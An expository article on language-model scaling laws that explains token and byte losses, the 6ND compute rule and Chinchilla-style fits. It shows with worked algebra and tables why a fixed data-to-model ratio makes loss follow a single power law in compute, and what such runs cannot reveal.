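# Holding the data-to-model ratio fixed to make language-model scaling predictable

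## Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A scaling law for language models is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates how well a model predicts text to its size, the amount of text it was trained on and the computation used in training. Developers use scaling laws mainly to forecast the performance of very large models, which they can usually afford to train only once. They first train a set of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the planned size. The accuracy of the forecast depends partly on how much training data each small model gets relative to its size. When this ratio is the same for every model, their prediction errors tend to lie on one smooth curve.

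### Tokens, bytes and next-token loss

Most language models process text as tokens, usually words or parts of words, which a program called a tokenizer cuts from the text using a fixed vocabulary. Computers store text as bytes, one for each English letter and often more for the characters of other scripts. The average length of a token in bytes, k, depends on the tokenizer and the text. A vocabulary of 1,024 tokens gives about 2.4 bytes per token and one of 8,192 gives about 3.7, according to *Parameter Golf* (2026), which analyses a contest in training very small models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 and turned 96 gigabytes of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 4.2 bytes each. A training set of D tokens therefore contains B = kD bytes.

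A model's parameter count, N, is the number of weights that training adjusts. Some of these weights are in the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers differ on whether to count them. Kaplan and colleagues leave them out because models of different depths then fall on a single trend. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) includes them. Including them hardly changes the count for a very large model but can double it for a small one. A network with 8 layers of width 512 has about 25 million parameters without embeddings, and its table for 50,257 tokens adds another 26 million.

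During training, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth gives 3 bits. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats loss and perplexity as interchangeable and describes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as the training of a text compressor. A coding scheme can give short codes to probable tokens, so the total loss in bits is close to the length of the compressed text. Loss measures the raw model, before the reinforcement learning that turns it into an assistant, but researchers can use it to forecast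 how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), so it is useful to predict the loss.

Loss per token is a poor basis for comparing models with different tokenizers, because a tokenizer with longer tokens leaves fewer of them to predict and makes each one harder. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, illustrate the problem with untrained models that give every token the same probability. The loss per token is then simply the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and the model with the smallest vocabulary comes out best although none of the models has learned anything. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which the tokenizer cannot change:

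bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token = (loss per token in nats) ÷ (k × ln 2)

The baseline model in *Parameter Golf*, with its 1,024-token vocabulary, reached 1.2244 bits per byte, or about 2.9 bits per token. A model that compressed the text equally well with the 8,192-token vocabulary would have a much higher per-token loss, 4.5 bits, and so look far worse. For comparison, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) lists 0.334 nats per byte, or about 0.48 bits per byte, for a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, on a different test set of recent text.

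Bits per byte is still not perfectly neutral. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that their untrained models also differ on this measure, with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scoring best on English web text. They also compared 85 versions of one network, each with its own tokenizer and all trained on the same documents. Bits per byte accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores even on the benchmark with the closest link, a set of school mathematics problems. These findings matter when the tokenizer changes, but not within a family of models that share a tokenizer and a test text, since k is then a constant and the two measures rank the models identically.

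### Six operations per parameter per token

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Almost all the arithmetic in a transformer, the standard network design for language models, is matrix multiplication, which uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, therefore takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token.

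The backward pass works out how to change the weights, and it costs twice as much. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online guide to training large models, gives the derivation. For each weight matrix the computer needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, so that it can update them, and the derivative with respect to the matrix's inputs, so that it can carry the calculation back to the layer before. Each derivative takes a matrix multiplication of the same size as the forward one, which adds 4 FLOPs. The total is 6 per parameter per token. The training arithmetic spent on one token, F, is thus about 6N, and the compute for the whole run is

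C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 20.2 × 10⁹ = 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the figure Hoffmann and colleagues list for a model of that size.

The rule leaves out the arithmetic that attention uses to compare each token with the others in its context, because those comparisons have no parameters of their own. By the guide's estimate, they increase compute by a fraction equal to the context length divided by eight times the width of the network. With a context of 2,048 tokens, the increase is 3% for a network of width 8,192 but 50% for one of width 512. So 6N underestimates compute by the largest fraction for the smallest models, which forecasters rely on. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights, so N in this formula should count only the weights that a token uses.

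### Power laws with a floor

A quantity follows a power law when multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of language models follows a power law in model size, data and compute. In their fit for model size, with plentiful data, each doubling of the parameters (excluding embeddings) multiplied the loss by 0.95.

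It cannot stay straight forever, since the next word in a text is rarely certain and no model can bring the loss to zero. Researchers therefore add a constant, the irreducible loss E:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

Plotted on logarithmic axes, this total loss bends and flattens as it nears E. Subtracting E leaves the reducible loss, the part that more data or a larger model can remove, and taking logarithms gives

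log(L − E) = log a − b × log C

which is a straight line with slope −b. Suppose that E is 1.7 and that three runs at 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOPs end at losses of 3.3, 2.5 and 2.1. The reducible losses are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so each hundredfold increase in compute halves them, and a run at 10²⁴ FLOPs should end at 1.7 + 0.2 = 1.9. A forecaster who ignored the floor and drew a straight line through the last two total losses would predict 1.76, which is too optimistic.

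The floor is a fitted value that nobody observes directly. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets it, under plausible assumptions, as an estimate of the entropy of the data, meaning the unpredictability that remains for a perfect predictor. This interpretation needs some caution because the estimate can depend on the formula used. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same public collection of training runs and got floors of 0.45 and 0.03. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data could not show how much of it was irreducible. A forecast can still be accurate despite this ambiguity if it does not extrapolate too far beyond the runs used in the fit.

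Some forecasts have extrapolated far beyond the compute used to make them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy shortly after the run began. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model card from the open language-model project Marin, reports a preregistered forecast for a run with 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and 10²³ FLOPs. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of its final loss.

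These successes came from teams that controlled their training recipes closely. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable. A line fitted to small runs predicts a large one only if the runs differ in little besides scale. For instance, a badly chosen learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) at one model size raises the loss at that point, which changes the slope of the line and skews the forecast.

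### Dividing compute between model and data

A power law in compute alone is silent on how to spend the compute. The same budget can pay for a large model with little training text or a small model with a lot of it, and the two will generally end at different losses. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and described the results with a formula in two variables:

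L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and B here is not the number of bytes. E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the added loss from limited model size, since even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of an ideal predictor. B/D^β is the added loss from limited training, which takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the formula assumes the model sees every token only once. When they repeated the same text many times, the loss eventually rose.

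Videau and colleagues fitted this formula to a grid of their own runs and got, after rounding, E = 1.75, A = 500, B = 710, α = 0.34 and β = 0.31. With those constants, three ways to use 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs compare as follows.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 100 billion | 500 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 2.78 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 2.64 |
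| 5 billion | 4 billion | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.75 |

The small model has more data than it can use well, and the large one has too little. The formula is least accurate in such cases. Videau and colleagues measured errors of several percent where model size and data were most out of balance, and traced them to the assumption that the two terms add. Even if that assumption is not exact, the loss for a given budget is lowest at a model size somewhere between these two.

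The compute-optimal split between model size and data is the one that gives the lowest loss for a given training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it from the lowest points of many training curves, from sets of runs with equal compute, and from the fitted formula. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, so parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. Their estimates of 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205 billion tokens for one with 10 billion are the source of the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

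*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) tested its scaling result at full scale by comparing two models trained with the same compute. Gopher, the earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or about one token per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, against 60.0% for Gopher. The ratio of 20 comes from one family of models and one kind of data, and later studies disagree about the best ratio and whether it stays constant as compute grows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the figure of 20 an empirical calibration that does not follow cleanly from the fitted constants.

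Many developers deliberately train on far more data than is compute-optimal, which is called over-training. For the same training compute, this produces a smaller model with a somewhat higher loss, but the smaller model costs less to run for as long as people use it, and that saving can outweigh the higher loss. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives two examples: OLMo-7B was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, 17.5 times the amount that the rule of 20 suggests, and Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion, more than ten times the suggested amount.

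A forecaster who trains a series of small models, often called a ladder, to predict a large run has to choose how much data each model gets. Giving every model the same number of tokens is simple, but the ratio of tokens to parameters then falls as the models grow. With 130 billion tokens, a model with 100 million parameters gets 1,300 tokens per parameter, while one with 10 billion gets only 13. Kaplan and colleagues worked largely with one fixed training length, and Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this contributed to the earlier conclusion that model size should grow much faster than data. Training every size at many lengths avoids the problem but takes a lot of compute, most of it for the longest runs of the largest models. Videau and colleagues report that frontier labs typically keep the number of tokens per parameter fixed and extend a single power law in compute. A forecaster with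 limited compute has to decide whether a fixed ratio is enough to make the large run predictable.

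## What the data-to-model ratio measures

Researchers express the amount of training data relative to model size in two main ways. The simpler one is the number of tokens per parameter:

r = D ÷ N

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) call r the token multiplier in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They include embedding parameters in N, and they trained models with r from 5 to 640. A value of about 20 was close to compute-optimal in their set-up.

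The second ratio measures the size of a model by its arithmetic. Videau, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2025), in *From Bytes to Ideas*, needed such a measure to compare ordinary token-based models with AU-Net, their design for a model that reads bytes. They define the data-to-model ratio as

γ = U ÷ F

U is the number of training units, which are tokens or bytes depending on the model's input. F is the number of training FLOPs per unit. For a token-based model, F is about 6N, so γ is roughly r ÷ 6, and 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to a γ of about 3.3. The same run has a different γ in tokens than in bytes, so a value quoted without its unit is ambiguous.

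### The arithmetic spent on one unit

For a standard transformer, *From Bytes to Ideas* gives the formula

F = 6N + 6dLS

Here N excludes embeddings, the width d is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, L is the number of layers, and S is the length of the training sequences. The first term is the six operations per parameter derived above. The second is the compute attention uses to compare tokens, which the 6N rule omits. One comparison multiplies two lists of d numbers and adds up the products, which takes 2d FLOPs. With S comparisons in each of L layers, the forward pass takes 2dLS FLOPs, and the backward pass brings the total to 6dLS.

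One of the models Gadre and colleagues trained has 24 layers of width 1,024, sequences of 2,048 tokens and about 308 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Its weights account for 1.85 billion FLOPs per token and attention for 0.30 billion, for a total F of 2.15 billion.

The attention term is approximate. After comparing tokens, attention computes a weighted average of their contents, which takes about as much computation again. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes this step, and its formula amounts to 12dLS. But a token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, on average about half of the sequence, so 6dLS is a fair estimate for software that skips the unused comparisons.

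Kaplan and colleagues count attention compute the same way as the AU-Net formula. In their networks N is about 12Ld², so attention adds a fraction S ÷ (12d) to the compute used by the weights. They dropped the attention term because most of their models were much wider than a twelfth of the sequence length.

### Why FLOPs and not parameters

Videau and colleagues took the idea of measuring size in FLOPs from *DeepSeek LLM*, a 2024 paper by Bi and colleagues. A parameter count is a good guide to compute only if the model uses every parameter once for every unit it reads. AU-Net does not, because its first stage runs on every byte while later stages run once per word or group of words. To find F per byte, one divides the FLOPs of each stage by the average number of bytes it handles at a time and adds the results.

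Parameter counts can therefore understate or overstate differences in compute between models. Videau and colleagues trained a plain byte-level transformer and a two-stage AU-Net, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. The transformer took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly eight times the AU-Net's 5 × 10²⁰. A four-stage AU-Net has 4.2 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the two-stage version, but uses only about 1.6 times as much compute per byte.

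The same measure is useful for more conventional models. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) uses FLOPs per token, excluding embeddings, on the grounds that parameter counts can distort comparisons between small and medium-sized models.

F also depends on the sequence length, but N does not. If the 24-layer model above were trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, its F would rise from 2.15 billion to 3.06 billion. With the same amount of training data, r would stay at 20 while γ fell from 3.8 to 2.7. F tracks training compute more closely than N does, but it is a worse guide to how much the network can store, because a longer sequence adds no weights.

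### Two meanings of "data per FLOP"

It is tempting to describe a constant γ as a constant amount of data per FLOP. The phrase is ambiguous, and its most natural reading is wrong. Data divided by the total compute of a run is

U ÷ C = U ÷ (F × U) = 1 ÷ F

This quantity has to fall as models grow, because keeping it constant would mean training models of only one size, which would defeat the purpose of a scaling study. Fixing γ instead holds constant the amount of data divided by the FLOPs spent on each unit of data. The table compares two runs at 20 tokens per parameter, with F taken as 6N.

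| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 200 billion |
| FLOPs per token (F) | 6 billion | 60 billion |
| Total compute (C) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Tokens ÷ FLOPs per token (γ) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Tokens per trillion FLOPs of total compute | 167 | 17 |

The larger run uses ten times as much data and ten times as much computation per token, so its total compute is a hundred times higher. The ratio of data to total compute falls tenfold, but γ does not change.

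### Compute and γ together fix the run

Once a developer has chosen a compute budget and a value of γ, both the model size and the amount of data follow. The two definitions are C = F × U and γ = U ÷ F. Multiplying them cancels F and gives γC = U². Dividing the first by the second cancels U and gives C ÷ γ = F². Hence

U = √(γC)

F = √(C ÷ γ)

With C = 1.2 × 10²⁰ and γ = 3.33, the product Cγ is 4 × 10²⁰, and its square root gives 20 billion training tokens. The quotient C/γ is 3.6 × 10¹⁹, and its square root gives 6 billion FLOPs per token, or about 1 billion parameters. This is the smaller run in the table. Quadrupling γ at the same budget halves the FLOPs per token and doubles the training data. If the budget is a hundred times larger and γ stays the same, both grow tenfold.

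Gadre and colleagues derive the equivalent relations for tokens per parameter, with C = 6ND:

D = √(rC ÷ 6)

N = √(C ÷ 6r)

At a fixed ratio, each compute budget determines one model size and one training length, so a list of compute budgets is enough to specify a ladder of models.

The hyperparameter summary in the appendix to *From Bytes to Ideas* mistakenly gives the total number of tokens as F²γ. By the same algebra, the number of tokens is Fγ, and F²γ is the compute for the whole run. In the example, Fγ is 20 billion tokens and F²γ is 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

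### Small models and the embedding tables

The choice of which ratio to hold constant hardly matters for large models but can matter a great deal for small ones, because attention and the embedding tables make up a large part of a small model.

Many models have two such tables. Looking up a token in the input table needs almost no arithmetic. The output layer uses the second table to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. For a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes 2Vd FLOPs in the forward pass, and so about 6Vd in training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) explicitly includes the forward-pass term in its count, but the AU-Net formula for F leaves out the output layer's FLOPs.

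The models of Gadre and colleagues show how much these choices matter. The following figures are calculated from the published widths and depths, assuming feed-forward layers of the usual size for this design. This assumption reproduces the published parameter totals. Every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, counting the parameters in both tables.

| Parameters | Share in embedding tables | Attention's share of F | γ, by the AU-Net formula | γ, with the output layer in F |
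|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 92% | 64% | 14 | 4.8 |
| 79 million | 65% | 24% | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| 154 million | 38% | 23% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 411 million | 25% | 14% | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 1.4 billion | 14% | 8% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 6.9 billion | 6% | 4% | 3.4 | 3.3 |

Although r is 20 throughout, γ computed with the AU-Net formula falls from 14 to 3.4. Gadre and colleagues held r constant, which in their smallest models is quite different from holding γ constant. *From Bytes to Ideas*, however, credits them with showing that a constant γ is key to smooth scaling laws.

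With the output layer included, γ is almost the same for every model from 154 million parameters upward, because two errors in the rule F = 6N nearly cancel. Counting the input table as if it needed arithmetic adds 6Vd, and leaving out attention subtracts 6dLS. The errors are equal when the vocabulary size V equals the number of layers L times the sequence length S. Here V is about 50,000, and with 24 layers and a sequence length of 2,048, LS is 49,152.

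This may also help explain why *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law methods, saw no visible effect in one of its comparisons when it replaced a more detailed count of compute with 6ND, including embeddings in N. But the cancellation depends on the model's design. In the token-based models trained alongside AU-Net, whose tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, the output layer adds about 75% to F at the smallest size and 8% at the largest.

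Reasonable evidence supports leaving embeddings out of the measure of model size. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fitted one scaling law with embedding parameters and one without. The two gave similar predictions near the models used for the fit, but in extrapolation the law without embeddings had less than a quarter of the other's error. *Distillation Scaling Laws* also found a tighter trend when embeddings were left out. *(Mis)Fitting* reports that, on one set of models, the fitted law differed substantially depending on whether embeddings were counted, and that the gap between the two laws widened at large scales.

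Leaving the same layers out of the compute is harder to defend. *Distillation Scaling Laws* cites earlier work in which this omission biased estimates for small models and contributed to the unusual exponents of Kaplan and colleagues. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) excludes embeddings from N but includes all arithmetic in C. The 6N rule held for its larger models but failed for the small ones, because N was as little as a fifth of the total parameter count. The best model size for each budget therefore had to be found by numerical search.

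The definition of γ uses the same F for the size of the model and the compute per unit, so this advice cannot fully apply to it. The most practical remedy is to state which layers F includes and to keep the smallest models in a ladder large enough that this choice has little effect on the result.

### Sparse models

Mixture-of-experts models have a total parameter count and an active count, which includes only the weights used for a given token. Tian and colleagues argue that neither is a reliable guide to how capable such a model will be. They trained a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, on 1 trillion tokens. It slightly outperformed a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with 6.1 billion parameters and the same training data. The ratio r of tokens to parameters was 164 for the dense model, and for the sparse model it was 57 by the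 total count and almost 1,200 by the active count.

FLOPs per token removes this ambiguity, because only the experts that a token visits add to F. But sparse and dense models with the same F are still not equivalent. When F is estimated as 6N, with N counting only active parameters, γ is about 27 for the dense model and 196 for the sparse one, yet they performed about equally well. Tian and colleagues also found that the best sparse model has a smaller F and more training data than the best dense model for the same compute budget. By their fitted formulas, the best sparse model's γ is more than twice the best dense model's at a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs.

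Sparse models with the same FLOPs per token can also differ in total size. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, list three designs with nearly the same FLOPs per token but between 5.28 billion and 10.02 billion total parameters, excluding embeddings. In their experiments, loss rose sharply when the total count came close to the active count, even though F was the same. They therefore specify a model by three numbers: FLOPs per token, active parameters and total parameters. A forecaster who uses γ for sparse models should keep the proportion of active weights roughly constant across the ladder, because otherwise models with equal γ may differ in ways that affect loss.

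Published values of F for these models may also include the backward pass. Both papers describe their measure as the compute for a forward pass, but Wan and colleagues' formula uses six FLOPs per active parameter, which covers the forward and backward passes together. Counting only the forward pass would give a third of that value and triple γ for the same run.

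## Why a fixed ratio turns the scaling law into a single power law

In *From Bytes to Ideas*, Videau and colleagues hold γ constant and call this "key to getting smooth scaling laws and predictable performance". Neither "smooth" nor "predictable" has a standard technical meaning. Here, a scaling law is smooth if the runs lie close to a straight line on a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute. It is predictable if a curve fitted to small runs has a small error on larger runs left out of the fit. A law can be smooth without being predictable, for instance if the line bends just beyond the largest run in the fit.

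The word "key" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a fixed ratio is enough to make the law smooth, or that no law is smooth without one. The usual two-variable formula for loss supports only the first reading, given some assumptions that hold approximately.

### Equal exponents give parallel lines

The argument starts from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and adds three premises:

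- Training compute is C = 6ND.
- Every model gets the same number of tokens per parameter, so D = rN.
- The exponents α and β are equal, so doubling the model shrinks its term by the same factor as doubling the data shrinks the other.

It also takes for granted that nothing else about the runs gets better or worse with size, such as the choice of learning rate.

As before, the first two premises give N = √(C ÷ 6r) and D = √(rC ÷ 6). Substituting these into the formula, and writing η for α/2, turns the two terms into

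A/N^α = A × 6^η × r^η × C^(−η)

B/D^α = B × 6^η × r^(−η) × C^(−η)

Both now contain the same power of C, so they can be added:

L = E + (a × r^η + b × r^(−η)) × C^(−η)

with a = A × 6^η and b = B × 6^η. This is the form that Gadre and colleagues derive. Once r is fixed, the bracket is just a number, and what remains is a single power law in compute with a floor. *Universal scaling law* (2026) gives this as the common form of scaling laws at a fixed number of tokens per parameter.

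On logarithmic axes the slope is −η, which does not depend on r, so the ratio affects only the height of the line. Runs at 20 tokens per parameter therefore fall on one line, and runs at 320 fall on a parallel one. The exponent η is half of α because a tenfold increase in compute makes the model and the data each only √10 times larger.

Fitted constants show how far apart the lines are. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, a collection of web text, with the two exponents forced to be equal. The rounded constants are E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = 0.353. They give η = 0.176, so 100 times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.44 at any fixed ratio. The bracket is smallest at r = (B/A)^(1/α), or about 20 tokens per parameter. It is 3% larger at 80 and 12% larger at 320, so a run at 320 tokens per parameter needs about 1.9 times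 as much compute as a run at 20 to reach the same loss.

If a ladder mixes ratios and the forecaster plots loss against compute alone, these gaps appear as scatter. They can also change the slope of the fitted line. For example, if the smallest model gets 320 tokens per parameter and the largest, with a hundred times the compute, gets 20, the measured slope is 0.202 instead of 0.176, because part of the improvement comes from the change in ratio. Extending this line to larger models at 20 tokens per parameter will predict too low a loss.

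The assumption that the two terms add is not exact, but the argument requires only that doubling both the model and the data always shrinks the reducible loss by the same factor. For example, *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) lists several recent studies that raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power q. At a fixed ratio with equal exponents, the sum is still a constant times C^(−η), so raising it to the power q gives another single power law, with slope −qη.

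The same algebra works for γ if loss depends on FLOPs per unit F and training units U in the way the formula describes for N and D. Because C = FU, the factors of 6 disappear, but the result is otherwise the same. The argument therefore favours fixing whichever ratio uses the measure of model size for which the formula holds.

### Unequal exponents bend the line slightly

If α and β differ, a fixed ratio gives

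L − E = A × (6r)^(α/2) × C^(−α/2) + B × (6/r)^(β/2) × C^(−β/2)

This sum of two different powers of C is not a power law. Its steepness on a log-log plot is an average of α/2 and β/2, weighted by each term's share of the reducible loss, so it lies between α/2 and β/2 at every ratio and budget. As compute grows, the term with the smaller exponent makes up more of the reducible loss, so the curve slowly flattens and a straight-line forecast predicts too low a loss.

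With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), the steepness stays between 0.14 and 0.17. At 20 tokens per parameter, it falls from 0.153 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.149 for one with 700 billion. A straight line on log-log axes through the reducible losses at 70 million and 7 billion parameters, extended to 700 billion, predicts a total loss of 1.812, while the formula gives 1.814. The error is about 0.1% after extrapolating ten-thousandfold in compute, provided that the floor E is known.

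The exponents may be even closer than those constants suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original runs from a published graph, reading each run's loss from the colour of its point, and refitted the formula. The new fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The exponents differ by 0.018, less than the standard error of either, so these data are consistent with equal exponents.

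Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy with the published constants to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped before reaching the best fit, as one of their lead authors later confirmed. Their paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The new fit implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, in line with how that model was trained, whereas the original fit implied about 70.

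Other evidence for equal exponents is weaker. If α equals β, the best model size grows as the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that exponent, 0.50, when they compared runs of equal compute on C4, and 0.53 on computer code. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* set its exponents equal because of the C4 result, so its fit is not independent evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original method in various ways and concluded that its guidance on dividing compute was robust. Hoffmann and colleagues also cite theoretical results for simpler settings that suggest an exponent of one half for both terms, but the measured exponents are well below that.

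Gadre and colleagues write that the slope stays constant with over-training even if α and β differ. Their appendix proves this for runs whose token-to-parameter ratio is a fixed multiple of the compute-optimal ratio, not for runs that all share the same ratio. The proof starts from the compute-optimal model size and token count for each budget, then divides the size and multiplies the tokens by the same factor. When the exponents differ, the optimal ratio changes with compute, as the appendix notes, so the number of tokens per parameter also changes across these runs.

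Those runs follow an exact power law because both terms fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). This requires data to grow in proportion to N^(α/β). The exponent α/β is 1.21 with the published constants of Hoffmann and colleagues and 0.95 with the new fit. The two fits draw on largely the same experiments, but the first implies that data should grow faster than the model and the second that it should grow more slowly. A constant ratio corresponds to an exponent of 1, which lies between the two, and the resulting curve stays close to a power law under either fit.

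### A fixed ratio compared with a fixed amount of data

The main alternative for a simple ladder is to train every model on the same number of tokens. The table applies Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants to three model sizes, first with 2 trillion tokens each and then with 20 tokens per parameter. It omits the slopes' minus signs.

| Parameters | Reducible loss, 2 trillion tokens | Slope from the row above | Reducible loss, 20 tokens per parameter | Slope from the row above |
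|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.330 | | 0.494 | |
| 70 billion | 0.231 | 0.155 | 0.247 | 0.151 |
| 700 billion | 0.186 | 0.095 | 0.124 | 0.150 |

With a fixed amount of data, the slope drops by more than a third from one step to the next, because enlarging the model doesn't reduce the data term. That term stays at 0.148 in all three runs, so its share of the reducible loss rises from less than half at 7 billion parameters to about four fifths at 700 billion.

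A straight line through the first two fixed-data runs predicts a reducible loss of 0.162 for the third, which is 13% too low. The equivalent forecast at a fixed ratio is 0.4% too low, even though it extrapolates to 100 times the compute instead of 10 times.

The contrast does not depend on the flaws in the published constants. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the slope at 2 trillion tokens falls from 0.225 to 0.158, while at 20 tokens per parameter it is 0.178 for both steps.

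The comparison is a little unfair to the fixed-data ladder, however, because it assumes that the forecaster subtracts the true floor E. In practice the floor is fitted along with everything else. When D is constant, the data term is constant too, and the formula becomes

L = (E + B/D^β) + A/N^α

This is an exact power law in model size with a higher floor, about 1.84 in the example. The curve is therefore smooth even without a fixed ratio, and a forecaster who fits that floor along with the other parameters can predict the loss of a larger model trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. But the higher floor applies only to that amount of data, so the curve cannot predict a run that also uses more data. Large runs usually use more data than the small runs before them, and a fixed-ratio ladder is designed for that case.

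### What runs at one ratio cannot determine

The main objection to reading "key" as "necessary" is that a forecaster can fit the two-variable formula directly to runs with different ratios, because it accepts any combination of model size and data. Gadre and colleagues treat the ratio as a variable in their fitted law and report that one fit predicts runs at very different ratios. Their work therefore shows that predictable scaling does not require a constant ratio.

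A single ratio also hides information. If every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, doubling the model always doubles the data, so no two runs differ in only one of them. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show what can still be learned. With equal exponents, the formula reduces to

L = E + ψ/N^α, where ψ = A + B × r^(−α)

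The runs determine ψ, but infinitely many pairs of A and B give the same ψ. The table compares the C4 constants with another pair chosen to give the same ψ at 20 tokens per parameter. The losses are for a model with 1 billion parameters.

| A | B | Reducible loss at r = 20 | Reducible loss at r = 400 | Best ratio implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 521 | 1,488 | 0.70 | 0.47 | about 20 |
| 200 | 2,410 | 0.70 | 0.33 | about 1,200 |

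These two laws give the same forecast for every run at 20 tokens per parameter, so no run at that ratio, however large, could distinguish them. Their forecasts for over-trained models differ widely, as do the ways of dividing a compute budget that they imply. A ladder of runs at a single ratio therefore cannot show that the ratio is a good one.

If the exponents differ, one term shrinks slightly faster than the other, so the two can in principle be separated, but the difference is hard to detect. Kricheli and colleagues measure this difficulty with the condition number, which indicates how much small errors in the measured losses can be magnified in the fitted constants. For A and B, the condition number grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. It was between 1,000 and 10,000 with the 14 model sizes in Kricheli and colleagues' experiments and a gap of 0.06, as in Hoffmann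 and colleagues' published fit. The computed confidence interval for A was roughly 10,000 times as wide as the one for ψ.

Kricheli and colleagues also tested the problem on models with 5 million to 77 million parameters, including embeddings. One set of runs used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other was a grid that combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data. They fitted four scaling-law formulas to each set and used them to predict the same held-out runs. The grid gave the smaller error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. For held-out runs that continued the pattern of the first set, the grid gave the smaller error in only 72% of comparisons, and the two sets did about equally well on two of the five text collections.

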